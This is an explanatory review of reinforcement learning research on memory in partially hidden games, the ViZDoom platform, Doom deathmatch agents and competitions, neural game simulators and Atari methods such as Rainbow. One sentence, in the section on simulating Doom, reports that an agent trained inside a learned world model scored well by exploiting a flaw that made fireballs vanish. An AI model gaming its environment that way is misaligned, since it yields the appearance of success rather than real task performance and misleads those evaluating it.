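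Atari is a poor test of which method remembers better. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) warns that an agent's improvement on such tests may come from its settings or the type of network rather than from handling hidden information better. One way to separate these causes is to test agents on two versions of the same game, one with the information hidden and one with it visible.

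Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, built ten small pixel games to study memory, each with a version that shows everything and a version that hides something. In their Breakout the ball sometimes disappears, and in Skittles the obstacles flicker. A fixed window of recent frames is enough for these two games. In the other eight, such as a version of Minesweeper that shows only the current square, the agent may need information from any point in the episode, so no fixed window is enough.

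They trained agents with seven types of memory and calculated two differences for each:

$$\text{observability gap} = J_{\text{memory, full view}} - J_{\text{memory, part hidden}}$$

$$\text{memory bias} = J_{\text{memory, full view}} - J_{\text{no memory, full view}}$$

Here $J$ is the return. The gap measures how much return an agent loses because it has to work out the hidden part. The bias measures how the memory changes the return when nothing is hidden.

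The table shows the returns of two recurrent networks on the easy versions of five games. The networks are the linear recurrent unit (LRU), which had the best overall return in these tests, and the MinGRU, a simplified relative of the LSTM.

| Game | LRU, full view | LRU, part hidden | MinGRU, full view | MinGRU, part hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.75 | −0.27 |
| Skittles | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
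| BattleShip | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| MineSweeper | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Navigator | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.33 |

Hiding information greatly reduced both networks' performance in Breakout and Skittles, although the hidden information was never far in the past. It barely affected the LRU in BattleShip, where the LRU had to remember much more. How far back an agent has to look therefore poorly predicts how hard the game will be for a recurrent network. A frame stack might well have done better in Breakout and Skittles, but Wang and colleagues did not test one.

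The memory bias was negative for every memory type, so on average memory lowered the score when the agent could already see everything. In an extreme case, the transformer scored 0.20 on the fully visible version of BattleShip, while a network without memory scored 0.70. When part of the board was hidden, the network without memory fell to 0.20 and the LRU scored 0.67. Wang and colleagues stress that they were not trying to rank the memory types and that other settings could change the order. But the lower scores with memory are consistent with the earlier Atari results, in which DRQN gained little in games where four screens were enough.

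The researchers also traced which past screens affected the agents' value estimates. In the fully visible games only the current screen matters, yet earlier screens, even uninformative ones, influenced the estimates in every game and with every type of memory. This makes the agents fragile. When the researchers added noise to a single screen, it could stay in the memory and change the chosen action 50 or even 100 steps later. A four-screen stack, by contrast, drops a corrupted screen after four decisions.

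This does not necessarily conflict with Hausknecht and Stone's finding that DRQN coped better than DQN with blank screens. They compared average scores, while Wang and colleagues looked at whether individual decisions changed. Blank screens also remove information without adding anything false.

Two members of the same group, with a colleague, then asked whether a recurrent network needs to learn how to remember. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) gave the recurrent layers fixed random weights and trained only the other layers, including the convolutional layers that process the screen and the layers that read the memory.

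The LRU shows why this can work. At each step it multiplies its memory by fixed numbers and adds the new input $x_t$, so the memory is a weighted sum of everything the agent has received:

$$h_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \Lambda^k B\, x_{t-k}$$

The matrix $B$ mixes the inputs, and $\Lambda$ contains the numbers that set how much the memory fades and rotates at each step. A number with magnitude 0.99 leaves about 8% of an input after 256 steps. Even with random weights, the memory holds past inputs in scrambled form, and the later layers can learn to extract the useful information.

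On four of the partly hidden pixel games, the frozen LRU had an average return of 0.694, compared with 0.624 for one whose recurrent weights were trained. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a close relative of the LSTM, did better when trained, with 0.676 compared with 0.643 when frozen. These differences are small, given only five training runs per agent. In a separate test, the agent had to recall a single bit after a long delay. The trained LRU was always right for delays of up to 512 steps, the frozen LRU for up to 256, and both versions of the GRU for up to 128.

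These results suggest that learning to read a memory can matter more than learning what to write into it, at least in these games. Freezing the recurrent weights also avoids part of the problem that R2D2 was designed to solve, because those weights don't change during training, although the visual layers that feed them still do. However, Wang, He and Jin cite an earlier study in which agents with frozen random recurrent networks failed at tasks that required counting or accumulating what they had seen.

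## What did the Doom-based platform ViZDoom add that Atari lacked?

Four screens are enough to play most Atari games well because the screen usually shows most of what matters. In a first-person shooter, a monster can stand behind the player for a minute without appearing on screen. ViZDoom, which Kempka and colleagues at Poznan University of Technology released in March 2016, let learning programs play such a shooter, Doom. As with Atari, the agent receives an image and responds by pressing buttons.

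### The case against Atari

Kempka and colleagues objected that Atari games are two-dimensional, hardly resemble the real world and show the action from a third-person view. A mobile robot sees a three-dimensional world from its own position, so its whole view changes when it turns, and near objects hide those behind them. They also thought that the best learning programs already outperformed people on Atari on average, and that the field therefore needed harder problems.

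Researchers had used first-person shooters before ViZDoom, but their programs read the positions of walls, enemies and items from the game's internal data, which human players usually can't see. ViZDoom's developers knew of no earlier study in which an agent learned to play a shooter from its screen images.

This case is based on resemblance, since the group did not test whether anything learned in Doom helps a robot. The group also concedes in a footnote that Doom is not fully three-dimensional. Its original levels are floor plans with varying heights, in which one room can't be above another.

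### Why Doom?

The ViZDoom team compared seven shooters. Half-Life 2 and Unreal Tournament 2004 gave no direct access to the screen image. Quake III Arena had no scripting language for new tasks, and its split between client and server made it hard to synchronise with a learning program. Doom 3 took up 2 gigabytes and had complex code, while the new Unreal Tournament needed more than 10 gigabytes and a powerful computer. Cube was small and simple, but its developers had not updated it since 2005.

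Doom needed 40 megabytes, its code was open, and its fans had spent years building free level editors. It also draws its picture on the computer's main processor, so a program can read the image without copying it from a graphics card, and the game can run on a server without a screen. ViZDoom uses ZDoom, a modernised version of the original engine.

### How the platform works

At each step, the agent receives the screen buffer, which is the rendered image as an array of pixels, and chooses a combination of buttons to press. It can also receive numbers such as its health and ammunition. A researcher can turn on a depth buffer, a second image that records the distance to the surface shown at each pixel, much as a robot's distance sensor would.

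In ViZDoom's synchronous mode, the game waits for the agent to choose an action. In the asynchronous mode, it runs at Doom's normal 35 frames per second, and a slow agent misses frames. Most training uses the synchronous mode so that each network update can take as long as necessary. In the spectator modes, a person plays and the program records the screens and actions.

A ViZDoom task, called a scenario, consists of a map, a script for what happens in it, a set of allowed buttons, rewards, and conditions for ending the episode. Researchers can build one in a visual editor and make it as hard as their algorithm can handle.

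On one processor core, ViZDoom produced nearly 7,000 low-resolution frames per second, 200 times faster than real time. *ViZDoom Competitions* (Wydmuch, Kempka and Jaśkowski, 2018) gives the resolution for that speed as 160 by 120 pixels and reports about 2,500 frames per second at 320 by 240. At low resolution, drawing a frame takes negligible time compared with training a network on it.

### One monster in a room

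The first experiment takes place in a rectangular room. The agent starts in the middle of one long wall, and a stationary monster appears at a random place along the opposite wall. The agent can step left, step right or shoot, and one hit kills the monster. The agent earns 101 points for the kill and loses 5 for a missed shot and 1 for every action, so it should line up quickly and fire once. The episode ends when the monster dies or after 300 frames.

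Kempka and colleagues trained a smaller variant of DQN with experience replay but no target network. Its input was only the latest screen, a colour image of 60 by 45 pixels. A single screen was enough because the monster stands still. The network had two convolutional layers with 32 filters each, followed by a layer of 800 units and eight outputs, one for each combination of the three buttons.

The group then varied the frame skip. They counted only the skipped frames, so a skip of 4 means one decision covers five frames, whereas DeepMind's frame skip of 4 covers four. Every agent made 600,000 decisions in training and played 10,000 test episodes afterward.

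| Frames skipped | Decisions per second | Average score | Standard deviation | Score when tested without skipping | Training episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 51.5 | 74.9 | 51.5 | 6,961 |
| 4 | 7 | 82.2 | 9.4 | 81.3 | 104,796 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 80.1 | 10.5 | 75.0 | 171,070 |
| 20 | 1.7 | 74.2 | 15.0 | 73.3 | 240,956 |
| 40 | 0.9 | 56.2 | 39.7 | 68.4 | 308,602 |

The agent that decided on every frame had the finest control but learned the slowest. It sometimes stood idle or walked away from the monster. It loses at least 300 points in an episode without a kill, so a few such failures can lower its average score and produce the large spread.

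The agent trained with four skipped frames still scored 81.3 when it had to decide on every frame, so the problem for the agent trained without skipping was in learning. With the same number of decisions, the agent trained with skipping had played 15 times as many episodes, so the comparison doesn't show how well the other agent would have played after equal time in the game. Skipping probably also helps exploration, since random single-frame steps mostly cancel out, and it puts fewer decisions between a good move and its reward.

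At the other extreme, an agent that skips 40 frames repeats each action for more than a second and can easily step past the monster. Its infrequent decisions explain part of its low score, which rose from 56.2 to 68.4 when the same agent could decide on every frame. The group recommended skipping between 4 and 10 frames, starting with a high number and lowering it during training.

### Medikits in a maze

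The group admitted that the first room was closer to a flat arcade game than to a three-dimensional world. In their second scenario, health gathering, the agent starts at a random place in a maze whose acid floor slowly drains its health. It has to pick up medikits and avoid blue vials of poison, both of which keep appearing in random places. It can move forwards and backwards and turn left and right.

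The agent scores 1 point for each tick (one thirty-fifth of a second) that it stays alive and loses 100 for dying. An episode lasts at most 2,100 ticks, or one minute, so the highest possible score is 2,100. An agent that stands still survives about 11 seconds and scores 284.

A medikit increases the agent's reward only later, by keeping it alive for more ticks, so the experiment used reward shaping. During training, the agent received 100 extra points for a medikit and lost 100 for a vial, but these points did not count towards the reported score. The discount factor was 1, so a tick survived at the end of the minute counted as much as the next one.

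The network had three convolutional layers. Its input was the last four states, each consisting of a screen of 120 by 45 pixels, the agent's health and the time elapsed. The agent skipped ten frames between decisions, so the four states covered just under a second. A medikit last seen two seconds earlier was no longer in the input.

After a million decisions and 29 hours, the average score had reached about 1,300 and was still rising slowly. The agent headed for medikits, backed out of dead ends and did not push against walls. It occasionally played a perfect game, but from some starting positions it survived no longer than a player acting at random.

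Kempka and colleagues saw that the agent avoided the poison clumsily and often hesitated, turning left and right on the spot. They thought this hesitation was the most likely cause of the lost points. The short history may contribute, but they did not test this. The scores also collapsed and recovered three times during training, and they could not explain why. One possible cause is the missing target network.

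The two experiments show that Q-learning from a first-person image is possible, which was their purpose. The group reported no human scores, so the results don't show how good the agents were. The group also didn't train a maze agent without the extra shaping rewards, so their effect is unknown.

### How the two platforms compare

| | Atari games in ALE | ViZDoom |
|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | Mostly flat scenes seen from outside | Through the player's eyes |
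| Hidden information | Often little more than motion and timing | Everything behind the player or around a corner |
| Top speed reported at launch | 6,000 frames per second, 100 times real time | Nearly 7,000 frames per second, 200 times real time |
| Tasks | Commercial games with their own scores | Maps, rules and rewards that researchers can write |
| Comparing results | A widely shared set of games | Many scenarios, with varying settings |

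The two speeds were measured on different computers several years apart, so they don't show that ViZDoom was faster than ALE. But ViZDoom offered a first-person world at about the speed researchers were used to from Atari. Other first-person platforms were slower. In the comparison by Wydmuch and colleagues, at 320 by 240 pixels, DeepMind Lab reached 100 frames per second on a CPU and 800 on a GPU, and the Minecraft-based Project Malmo reached 120.

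Later versions of ViZDoom can also label every visible object, list objects that are out of view and draw a map from above. Researchers can therefore test agents with and without this extra information.

ViZDoom lets researchers write their own maps and rewards, so they can isolate a single skill, such as aiming, but they can also make the task suit their method. Custom scenarios therefore lack one of Atari's main advantages, which is that people outside the research designed the games.

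Results are also harder to compare. *GameWAM* (2026), a general game-playing model, reports average rewards on four ViZDoom maps. *Player-1* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses ten maps and rescales the rewards with its own factors, so the two papers' overall scores are not comparable. Even the standard scenarios have changed. According to ViZDoom's *Release Notes* (2026), the developers unified the resolution and other display settings of all the default environments in February 2026 and gave them a new version number.

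### Simulating Doom with neural networks

ViZDoom's most widely noticed later use was as a source of recordings. A network trained on enough screens and the actions between them can learn to predict the next screen, and a person can then play inside the predictions. Ha and Schmidhuber trained such a network, called a world model, on one ViZDoom scenario in 2018 and then trained an agent entirely inside it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that the agent scored well partly by exploiting a flaw in the model that let it make incoming fireballs vanish, which the real game does not allow.

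Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, did this at a much larger scale with GameNGen. They first trained an agent in ViZDoom for 50 million steps, giving it the screen and the in-game map as input. They recorded its play from the first random moves onwards so that the data covered different levels of skill. They then retrained Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images by removing noise step by step, on 70 million of the recorded examples. The retrained model predicts each new screen from the last 64 screens and actions.

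GameNGen ran at 20 frames per second on a single specialised chip. Ten people compared short clips of the simulation with clips of the real game. They picked out the real one 58% of the time with 1.6-second clips and 60% of the time with 3.2-second clips. With three-second clips taken after 5 to 10 minutes of play, they were right half the time, no better than guessing.

These clips were too short to test whether the simulation obeys the game's rules for long. GameNGen's 64 past screens cover only 3.2 seconds, so it has to infer anything older from what is visible. The ammunition count, for example, often indicates whether the player has already cleared an area. But if the player keeps shooting at nothing, GameNGen may produce an enemy, because the recorded agent usually shot when enemies were there. Adding more past screens barely helped. By a standard measure of image accuracy, going from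 one to two improved predictions about three times as much as going from two to 64.

ViZDoom also made such errors measurable, because it can record the exact game state behind every screen. Zhao, Wu and Xia (2026), in *FANE*, used it to record more than 70 hours of play with health, ammunition and enemies logged for each frame. They used detectors to count events the rules forbid, such as ammunition falling without a shot or dead monsters reappearing. Video models without an explicit game state broke the rules 24 to 43 times per minute on maps that were not in their training data. The paper's own system, which tracks the state in a separate network, stayed close to the rate that the same detectors found in real footage.

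*PlayGen2* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), trained on about 500 hours of ViZDoom play, stores walls and objects in a three-dimensional memory, so a corridor is still there when the player turns away and looks back. Distant objects stay in the memory, but the model stops simulating them until they are near the player again. *MultiGen* (2026) used more than 10 million ViZDoom frames for a simulation in which several players share one map.

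### Maintenance and other recent uses

ViZDoom's developers still maintain it in their free time. Version 1.3.0, from February 2026, added the original Doom levels as ready-made environments and new ways to reward common events such as kills. It also fixed a bug that kept animated textures from restarting with each episode. Because of that bug, the same play could produce different pixels, even in the synchronous modes that the 2016 paper had described as deterministic. The Python Package Index lists version 1.3.2, with files from October 2026. For legal reasons, the package can't include Doom's original graphics, so agents see the free replacement, Freedoom, unless users supply their own copy of the originals.

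Some recent work uses the platform's extra outputs. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in 3D Environments through Semantic Segmentation* trained a network to divide the screen into objects, using ViZDoom's object labels as the correct answers. In *Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters*, Golchinfar, Vaziri and Marquardt (2026) used the spectator mode to record 31,645 moments of human play, with depth data, in a scenario where monsters approach from all sides. A network with 1.3 million weights trained on these recordings made 178 kills in ten episodes, while four large language models made 13 combined. The language models had no training on the scenario and received the screen as a grid of text characters, so the result is weak evidence of how well such models play from images.

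*Reusing Multimodal Agents* (2026) also still used the room with one monster, to evaluate sound design in games. *Gradient-Based Neuroplastic Adaptation for Concurrent Optimization of Neuro-Fuzzy Networks* (2025) repeats the 2016 argument, giving the two-dimensional, third-person view of Atari games as a reason for choosing ViZDoom.

ViZDoom's speed is now less of an advantage, since newer environments run many games at once on a graphics processor. *JAXenstein* (2026) rebuilds simple versions of ViZDoom's tasks this way, using the rendering method of the older shooter Wolfenstein 3D. It has no other characters or movable objects yet, so it can replace ViZDoom for navigating mazes but not for fighting.

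## How well did agents play Doom against bots and people?

The first ViZDoom agents faced a single motionless monster or no enemies. Within months, researchers were training agents for deathmatch, a timed contest in which every player fights all the others and returns elsewhere on the map soon after dying. The score is counted in frags, which are kills minus suicides. Suicides are common because an exploding rocket also hurts the player who fired it. Agents usually trained against Doom's built-in bots, which follow hand-written rules and can read the game's internal data.

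In *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lample and Chaplot (2016) started with a plain deep recurrent Q-network (DRQN). It did well in simple scenarios where it could only turn or attack. In deathmatch it fired constantly, and scored only if an enemy happened to cross its line of fire. A small penalty for using ammunition made no difference, and with a large one the agent never fired. Lample and Chaplot concluded that the network could not reliably tell whether an enemy was in view.

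### Learning to recognise enemies

To fix this, they modified the game engine to report which kinds of object were visible in each training screen. They used only one of these labels, whether an enemy was in view. A second network output predicted this label from the convolutional features, and training reduced the prediction error and the Q-learning error together. Because both tasks shared the same filters, the filters had to learn to distinguish an enemy from a wall. The LSTM never received the label, and during matches the agent had to rely on the screen.

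After a few hours of training, the network detected enemies with 90% accuracy. After 65 hours, the best kill-to-death ratio was above 4 with the extra output and below 2 without it. Sharing the filters seems to have been essential. When Lample and Chaplot trained a separate network to detect enemies and fed its predictions to the LSTM, the agent did no better than the plain DRQN.

This agent therefore played from pixels but did not learn from pixels and score alone, as DQN had on Atari.

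Lample and Chaplot also used the first four observations of each replayed sequence only to fill the network's empty memory, then trained on the next five steps. R2D2 later used a similar burn-in period.

### Separate networks for moving and fighting

An agent controlled by a single network tended to "camp", waiting in one area for enemies to arrive. Lample and Chaplot therefore trained a second network, an ordinary DQN, that could only move forward and turn. It took over whenever the first network detected no enemy or the agent was out of ammunition.

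Kills were too rare to learn from on their own, so both networks trained with reward shaping. The fighting network gained points for picking up items and lost points for being hurt or using ammunition. The navigation network gained points for picking up items and covering distance, and lost points for walking on lava. The distance reward discouraged it from turning in circles.

Lample and Chaplot tested their agent, Arnold, against built-in bots for 15 minutes per map. One version trained and played on a single map with only a rocket launcher. Another trained on 10 maps with varied wall textures and played on three new ones, starting with a pistol and finding other weapons.

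| Maps | Navigation network | Items collected | Kills | Deaths | Suicides | Kills per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One known map | No | 14 | 167 | 36 | 15 | 4.64 |
| One known map | Yes | 46 | 138 | 25 | 10 | 5.52 |
| 10 training maps | No | 52.9 | 43.0 | 15.2 | 1.7 | 2.83 |
| 10 training maps | Yes | 92.2 | 66.8 | 14.6 | 3.1 | 4.58 |
| 3 test maps | No | 62.3 | 32.0 | 10.0 | 0.3 | 3.12 |
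| 3 test maps | Yes | 94.7 | 43.0 | 6.0 | 1.3 | 6.94 |

Navigation helped most on the larger sets of maps, where the agent had to find better weapons. On the known map it improved the kill-to-death ratio but reduced frags, the usual deathmatch score, from 152 to 128. That map was small and full of bots, so an agent could find plenty of targets without exploring.

The agent clearly could play on maps it had never seen. Its ratio was higher there than on the training maps, but that doesn't mean it played better. The agent had not learned to look up or down, so stairs and changes of height made aiming harder, and the test maps had fewer of them.

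### Training against stronger and stronger enemies

Wu and Tian (2017), in *Training Agent for First-Person Shooter Game with Actor-Critic Curriculum Learning*, describe an agent called F1 that needed no labels for enemies. It used a variant of A3C, which is an actor-critic method. One output of the network, the actor, gives a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ for each action. Another, the critic, estimates the value $V(s)$ of the current situation. The actor's weights $w$ change according to

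$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big(R_t - V(s_t)\big)\,\nabla_w \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + \beta\,\nabla_w H(\pi)$$

The action becomes more likely if the return $R_t$ is higher than the critic's estimate and less likely if it is lower. The last term rewards entropy $H$, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, so that the agent keeps trying different actions. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the size of the two effects.

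Training this way directly on the competition map, against eight built-in bots, did not produce a sensible player. Wu and Tian therefore used a curriculum, a series of increasingly difficult tasks. F1 began in a square arena with four pillars, against bots that moved at a fifth of full speed, had 40 health points instead of 100 and carried only pistols. Over eight levels, the bots became faster and tougher and switched to rocket launchers. The better F1 scored, the more often it trained on harder levels. F1 then moved to the competition map. It also trained with shaping rewards, including a penalty for staying in one place.

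F1 had no recurrent memory. Its input was the last four screens, an enlarged view of the centre of each for aiming, and its own health and ammunition. To test whether it used motion, Wu and Tian replaced the four screens with four copies of the newest one. The average score on the competition map fell from 10.3 frags to 8.5. When they reversed the order of the screens, it fell to 2.4. The first test better measures how much motion helped, because reversing the screens also gives the agent false information.

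After training F1, Wu and Tian added hand-written rules that made it turn faster and freed it when it was stuck. The rules raised its average from 8.7 frags to 10.3.

### Predicting health, ammunition and kills

*Learning to Act by Predicting the Future* (Dosovitskiy and Koltun, 2016) introduced direct future prediction (DFP), which trains a network to predict several measurements separately, whereas Q-learning and actor-critic methods learn from a single reward. The network takes as input the current screen and the agent's health, ammunition and kill count. For every possible action, it predicts how much each measurement will have changed after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 decisions, the last of which is 3.66 seconds ahead.

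The agent then chooses the action with the best weighted sum of predictions:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a\; \mathbf{g}^{\top} F(o_t, a, \mathbf{g})$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation, including the measurements, $F$ is the network's list of predictions, and $\mathbf{g}$ is a list of weights that represents the goal. Suppose there is only one time offset, health and ammunition each have a weight of 0.5, and kills have a weight of 1. If the network predicts that shooting will use 1 unit of ammunition and bring 0.8 kills, shooting scores −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3. If it predicts that retreating will gain 0.4 units of health, retreating scores 0.2, so the agent shoots.

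DFP trains by ordinary supervised learning, and the target for each decision is what happened in the game over the next few seconds. The targets never include the network's own estimates, which avoids one of the causes of instability in DQN.

Dosovitskiy and Koltun compared the methods in one-minute episodes. In the first scenario below, the agent had to collect medikits in a maze, and in the other two it also fought monsters.

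| Scenario | Measure | DQN | A3C | DFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medikits and poison | Final health | 25.4 | 59.3 | 84.1 |
| Battle in a simple maze | Kills | 1.2 | 5.6 | 33.5 |
| Battle in a complex maze | Kills | 0.4 | 6.7 | 16.5 |

In the battles, DQN and A3C trained on a weighted sum of the same three measurements that DFP used, so different rewards do not explain DFP's advantage. Keeping the measurements separate helped. In a battle maze with varied textures, DFP made 22.6 kills when it predicted all three measurements at every offset, 10.3 when it predicted only kills, and 5.0 when it predicted only kills at the longest offset.

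The weights on ammunition, health and kills can be changed after training, sometimes with surprising results. When Dosovitskiy and Koltun gave weight only to kills, the agent made 11.5 kills instead of about 33.6 and ended with almost no ammunition or health. DFP predicts less than four seconds ahead, which is probably too short to capture how medikits and ammunition lead to more kills later.

Varied training scenes were important too. An agent that trained in the simple maze with one set of textures scored 33.6 kills there but only 3.9 when the walls looked different. Training on 90 differently textured versions raised the score on new textures to 22.6. Dosovitskiy and Koltun used this kind of training, with a larger network, for their competition agent, IntelAct.

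### The 2016 and 2017 competitions

ViZDoom's developers organised the Visual Doom AI Competition to test such agents against one another. Wydmuch and colleagues describe its first two years. Teams could train their agents with any data or tools, including labels from the game engine. During matches, the agents received only what a human player can see, and the game ran at normal speed without pausing for them to act.

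Track 1 used a known map and rocket launchers, while Track 2 used unseen maps with various weapons. Nine agents played in Track 1 each year, and seven are in the results for Track 2.

| Competition | Maps | First (frags) | Second (frags) | Third (frags) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, Track 1 | 1 known | F1 (559) | Arnold (413) | Clyde (393) |
| 2016, Track 2 | 3 unseen | IntelAct (256) | Arnold (164) | TUHO (51) |
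| 2017, Track 1 | 1 known | Marvin (248) | Arnold2 (245) | Axon (215) |
| 2017, Track 2 | 5 unseen | Arnold4 (275) | YanShi (273) | IntelAct (221) |

Neither F1 nor IntelAct entered the other's track in 2016, so the results do not show which was stronger. The agents' performance varied widely. The last agent in Track 1 finished with −578 frags after killing itself 727 times.

Arnold died only five times in Track 2, compared with 83 for IntelAct, largely because Arnold's developers had programmed it to crouch all the time. No agent that year could aim up or down, so many shots passed over it. The organisers disabled crouching in 2017 because hard-coding a single key press gave such a large advantage.

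Frag counts from 2016 and 2017 are not comparable because in 2017 the organisers held fewer matches and made players wait ten seconds after dying. The organisers also entered the 2016 winners again, and how those agents placed is a better sign of progress. F1 came fifth in Track 1 with 164 frags, and IntelAct came third in Track 2.

The stronger agents of 2017 relied on more human help as well as better learning. Marvin first trained on recordings of people playing, and a hand-written aiming routine took over when its network was unsure. YanShi combined an enemy detector, a mapping program, a search algorithm and manual rules with the previous year's winning agents. Arnold's developers replaced its navigation network with a rule to run straight ahead after about a second of standing still. Arnold4 won Track 2 with this rule, which suggests that much of the navigation network's benefit came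 from keeping the agent moving.

### Agents against people

Lample and Chaplot claimed that their agent outperformed average human players. They compared it with 20 people on the known map. The agent and the people first played separate three-minute games against ten bots, then five-minute games against each other.

| Average per game | Person against bots | Agent against bots | Person against agent | Agent against person |
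|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kills | 12.6 | 27.6 | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| Deaths | 8.3 | 5.0 | 11.2 | 6.0 |
| Suicides | 3.6 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Kills per death | 1.52 | 5.12 | 0.49 | 1.33 |

The 5.12 is probably a misprint, since 27.6 divided by 5.0 is 5.52, although Chaplot (2021) repeats it in *Building Intelligent Autonomous Navigation Agents*. The agent's other figures against bots are exactly one fifth of its results from the 15-minute test, where the ratio was also 5.52, so they seem to come from that test and not from separate three-minute games.

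The agent still did much better than these players, but it had the advantage of having trained for days on the map used for the games. Lample and Chaplot do not describe the players' experience, though they thank Carnegie Mellon students for help with testing. The players were not careful with rockets, since more than a quarter of their deaths against the agent were suicides. Without the suicides, the agent led by 8.0 kills to 5.5, a smaller gap than the ratios suggest.

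The competition organisers reached the opposite conclusion, judging that no agent came close to human competence in 2016 and that the 2017 agents were still weaker than people. One of the organisers could consistently beat all the 2017 agents by a wide margin, although it took effort and concentration. Wu and Tian mention a recorded match between a person and several agents from 2016, in which F1 led the person for only about half a minute.

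These results are compatible because they concern different players. The organiser knew Doom and the agents well, while Lample and Chaplot averaged the results of 20 people of unknown skill. The organisers' claim is hard to check precisely because they published no scores from their own matches, but the competition records show weaknesses that a skilled player could exploit. People rarely shoot without seeing an enemy, but in Track 2 in 2017 an enemy was in view for only 55% of Arnold4's shots. The highest share for any agent was YanShi's 76%. Some agents fired wildly at walls with certain textures. Many let opponents walk past without chasing them, apparently because they had little memory of anyone who left the screen.

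### What agents have achieved since

In 2018 the organisers replaced the Track 1 task with finishing randomly generated single-player levels. AIcrowd's *Visual Doom AI Competition 2018* (2018) reports that 51 teams submitted 204 agents. The four best then played ten new, easy levels. Wydmuch (2018) explains in *CIG 2018 Re-evaluation of Track 1* that TSAIL, from Tsinghua University and Tencent, won after the organisers corrected the evaluation. It finished some levels in under half a minute, but three of its times are exactly five minutes, probably the time limit. Wydmuch and Kempka (2018) wrote in *CIG 2018 Competition Results* that the deathmatch agents had improved again, while the single-player task seemed harder.

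A later, much larger experiment used *Sample Factory* (Petrenko, Huang and colleagues, 2020), a training system that could process more than 140,000 ViZDoom frames per second on one machine. It runs the game, chooses actions and updates the network in separate processes, so none has to wait long for the others.

Eight agents were trained as a group with population-based training. Each agent learns in the usual way, while the program regularly changes the settings of the weaker ones, such as learning rates and reward weights, and replaces the worst with copies of the best. The agents could use all the controls available to a person, including switching weapons and opening doors. They received the screen and information such as health and ammunition as input.

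The agents won every match against the built-in bots at the highest difficulty. They averaged 80.5 kills to 12.6 in deathmatch and 34.7 to 3.6 in one-on-one duels. Petrenko and colleagues then trained another eight agents by self-play, with the agents fighting only one another. Each played 2.5 billion frames, together totaling about 18 years of game time. In 100 duels, the best self-play agent beat the best bot-trained agent 78 times, lost three times and drew 19 times.

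The bot-trained agent had learned to beat one kind of opponent and did badly against another, so a perfect record against bots can be a poor measure of general skill. Petrenko and colleagues considered even their self-play agents weaker than expert people. They pointed out that an expert can hear an opponent fire or pick up ammunition in another room, while the agents received no sound.

*A Memory Driven Self-learning Combat Agent Architecture in a 3D Virtual Environment* (2025) addresses two of these gaps with an agent that has a memory module and receives sound as well as images. The agent outperformed rule-based methods in ViZDoom, which are much easier to beat than an expert player.

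Other researchers have kept using the 2016 methods. *Combo-Action* trains a DRQN to choose among sequences of actions and to detect enemies as an extra task. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (2021) tests reward shaping and separate agents for navigation and combat. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) still presents F1 as a notable study of ViZDoom deathmatch.

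Not every ViZDoom task called "Deathmatch" is scored in frags. In the two-minute version that Ouyang and colleagues used in 2026, each kill earns from 1 point for the easiest type of enemy to 10 for the most valuable, so a score of 20 could mean 20 kills or two.

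## How far have Atari scores risen since, and at what cost?

On the set of 57 Atari games that later papers adopted, DQN's median score was 79% of the human tester's. Since then, some groups have let their agents play almost without limit, aiming for the highest possible score. By 2020 one of these agents had outscored the human tester in all 57 games, although it needed about 41 years' worth of play to do so in the slowest game. Other groups have limited their agents to about two hours of play per game.

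### Repairing DQN part by part

The first gains came from fixing individual weaknesses in DQN. Van Hasselt and colleagues showed that DQN substantially overestimated action values in some games, and Double Q-learning reduced this overestimation.

Prioritised replay changed which stored steps the network trains on. DQN draws them all with equal probability, so it spends most of its updates on steps it already predicts well. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, instead recorded the network's latest error $\delta_i$ on each step $i$ and drew the step with probability

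$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}, \qquad p_i = |\delta_i| + \text{a small constant}$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$, the program is about four times as likely to draw a step with an error of 1 as one with an error of 0.1. This makes surprising events look more common than they are, so the program also shrinks the updates from steps it draws often. With this change alone, DQN scored higher in 41 of 49 games.

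Distributional values give the network more to learn from each step. Suppose one action always leads to a return of 4, while another leads to 8 half the time and to 0 otherwise. DQN gives both a value of 4, so it cannot represent the difference. A distributional network outputs a probability for each of 51 possible returns between −10 and 10. The program builds the training target by shrinking the next state's distribution by the discount factor and shifting it by the reward. The agent still chooses the action with the highest average return.

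*Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined these three changes with three others. One of the others, multi-step learning, adds up the real rewards from three decisions before using the network's estimate, so earlier decisions get credit for a reward sooner. The median score was 117% for Double DQN, 140% with prioritised replay added, 164% for DQN with distributional values, and 223% for Rainbow. Rainbow took 7 million emulator frames, or 32 hours of play, to match DQN's result after 200 million.

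The group then removed one part at a time. Removing prioritised replay or multi-step learning hurt performance most. Distributional values made no visible difference for the first 40 million frames but helped later. Removing double Q-learning barely changed the median, probably because Rainbow cannot represent a return above 10. That limit already keeps the estimates down, and in some games it made them too low.

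### Billions of frames

Rainbow played one copy of a game at a time. Ape-X, which DeepMind published in 2018, ran hundreds of copies in parallel and stored their experience in one prioritised memory, from which a single network learned. It reached a median of 434% using 22.8 billion frames per game, or 12 years of play.

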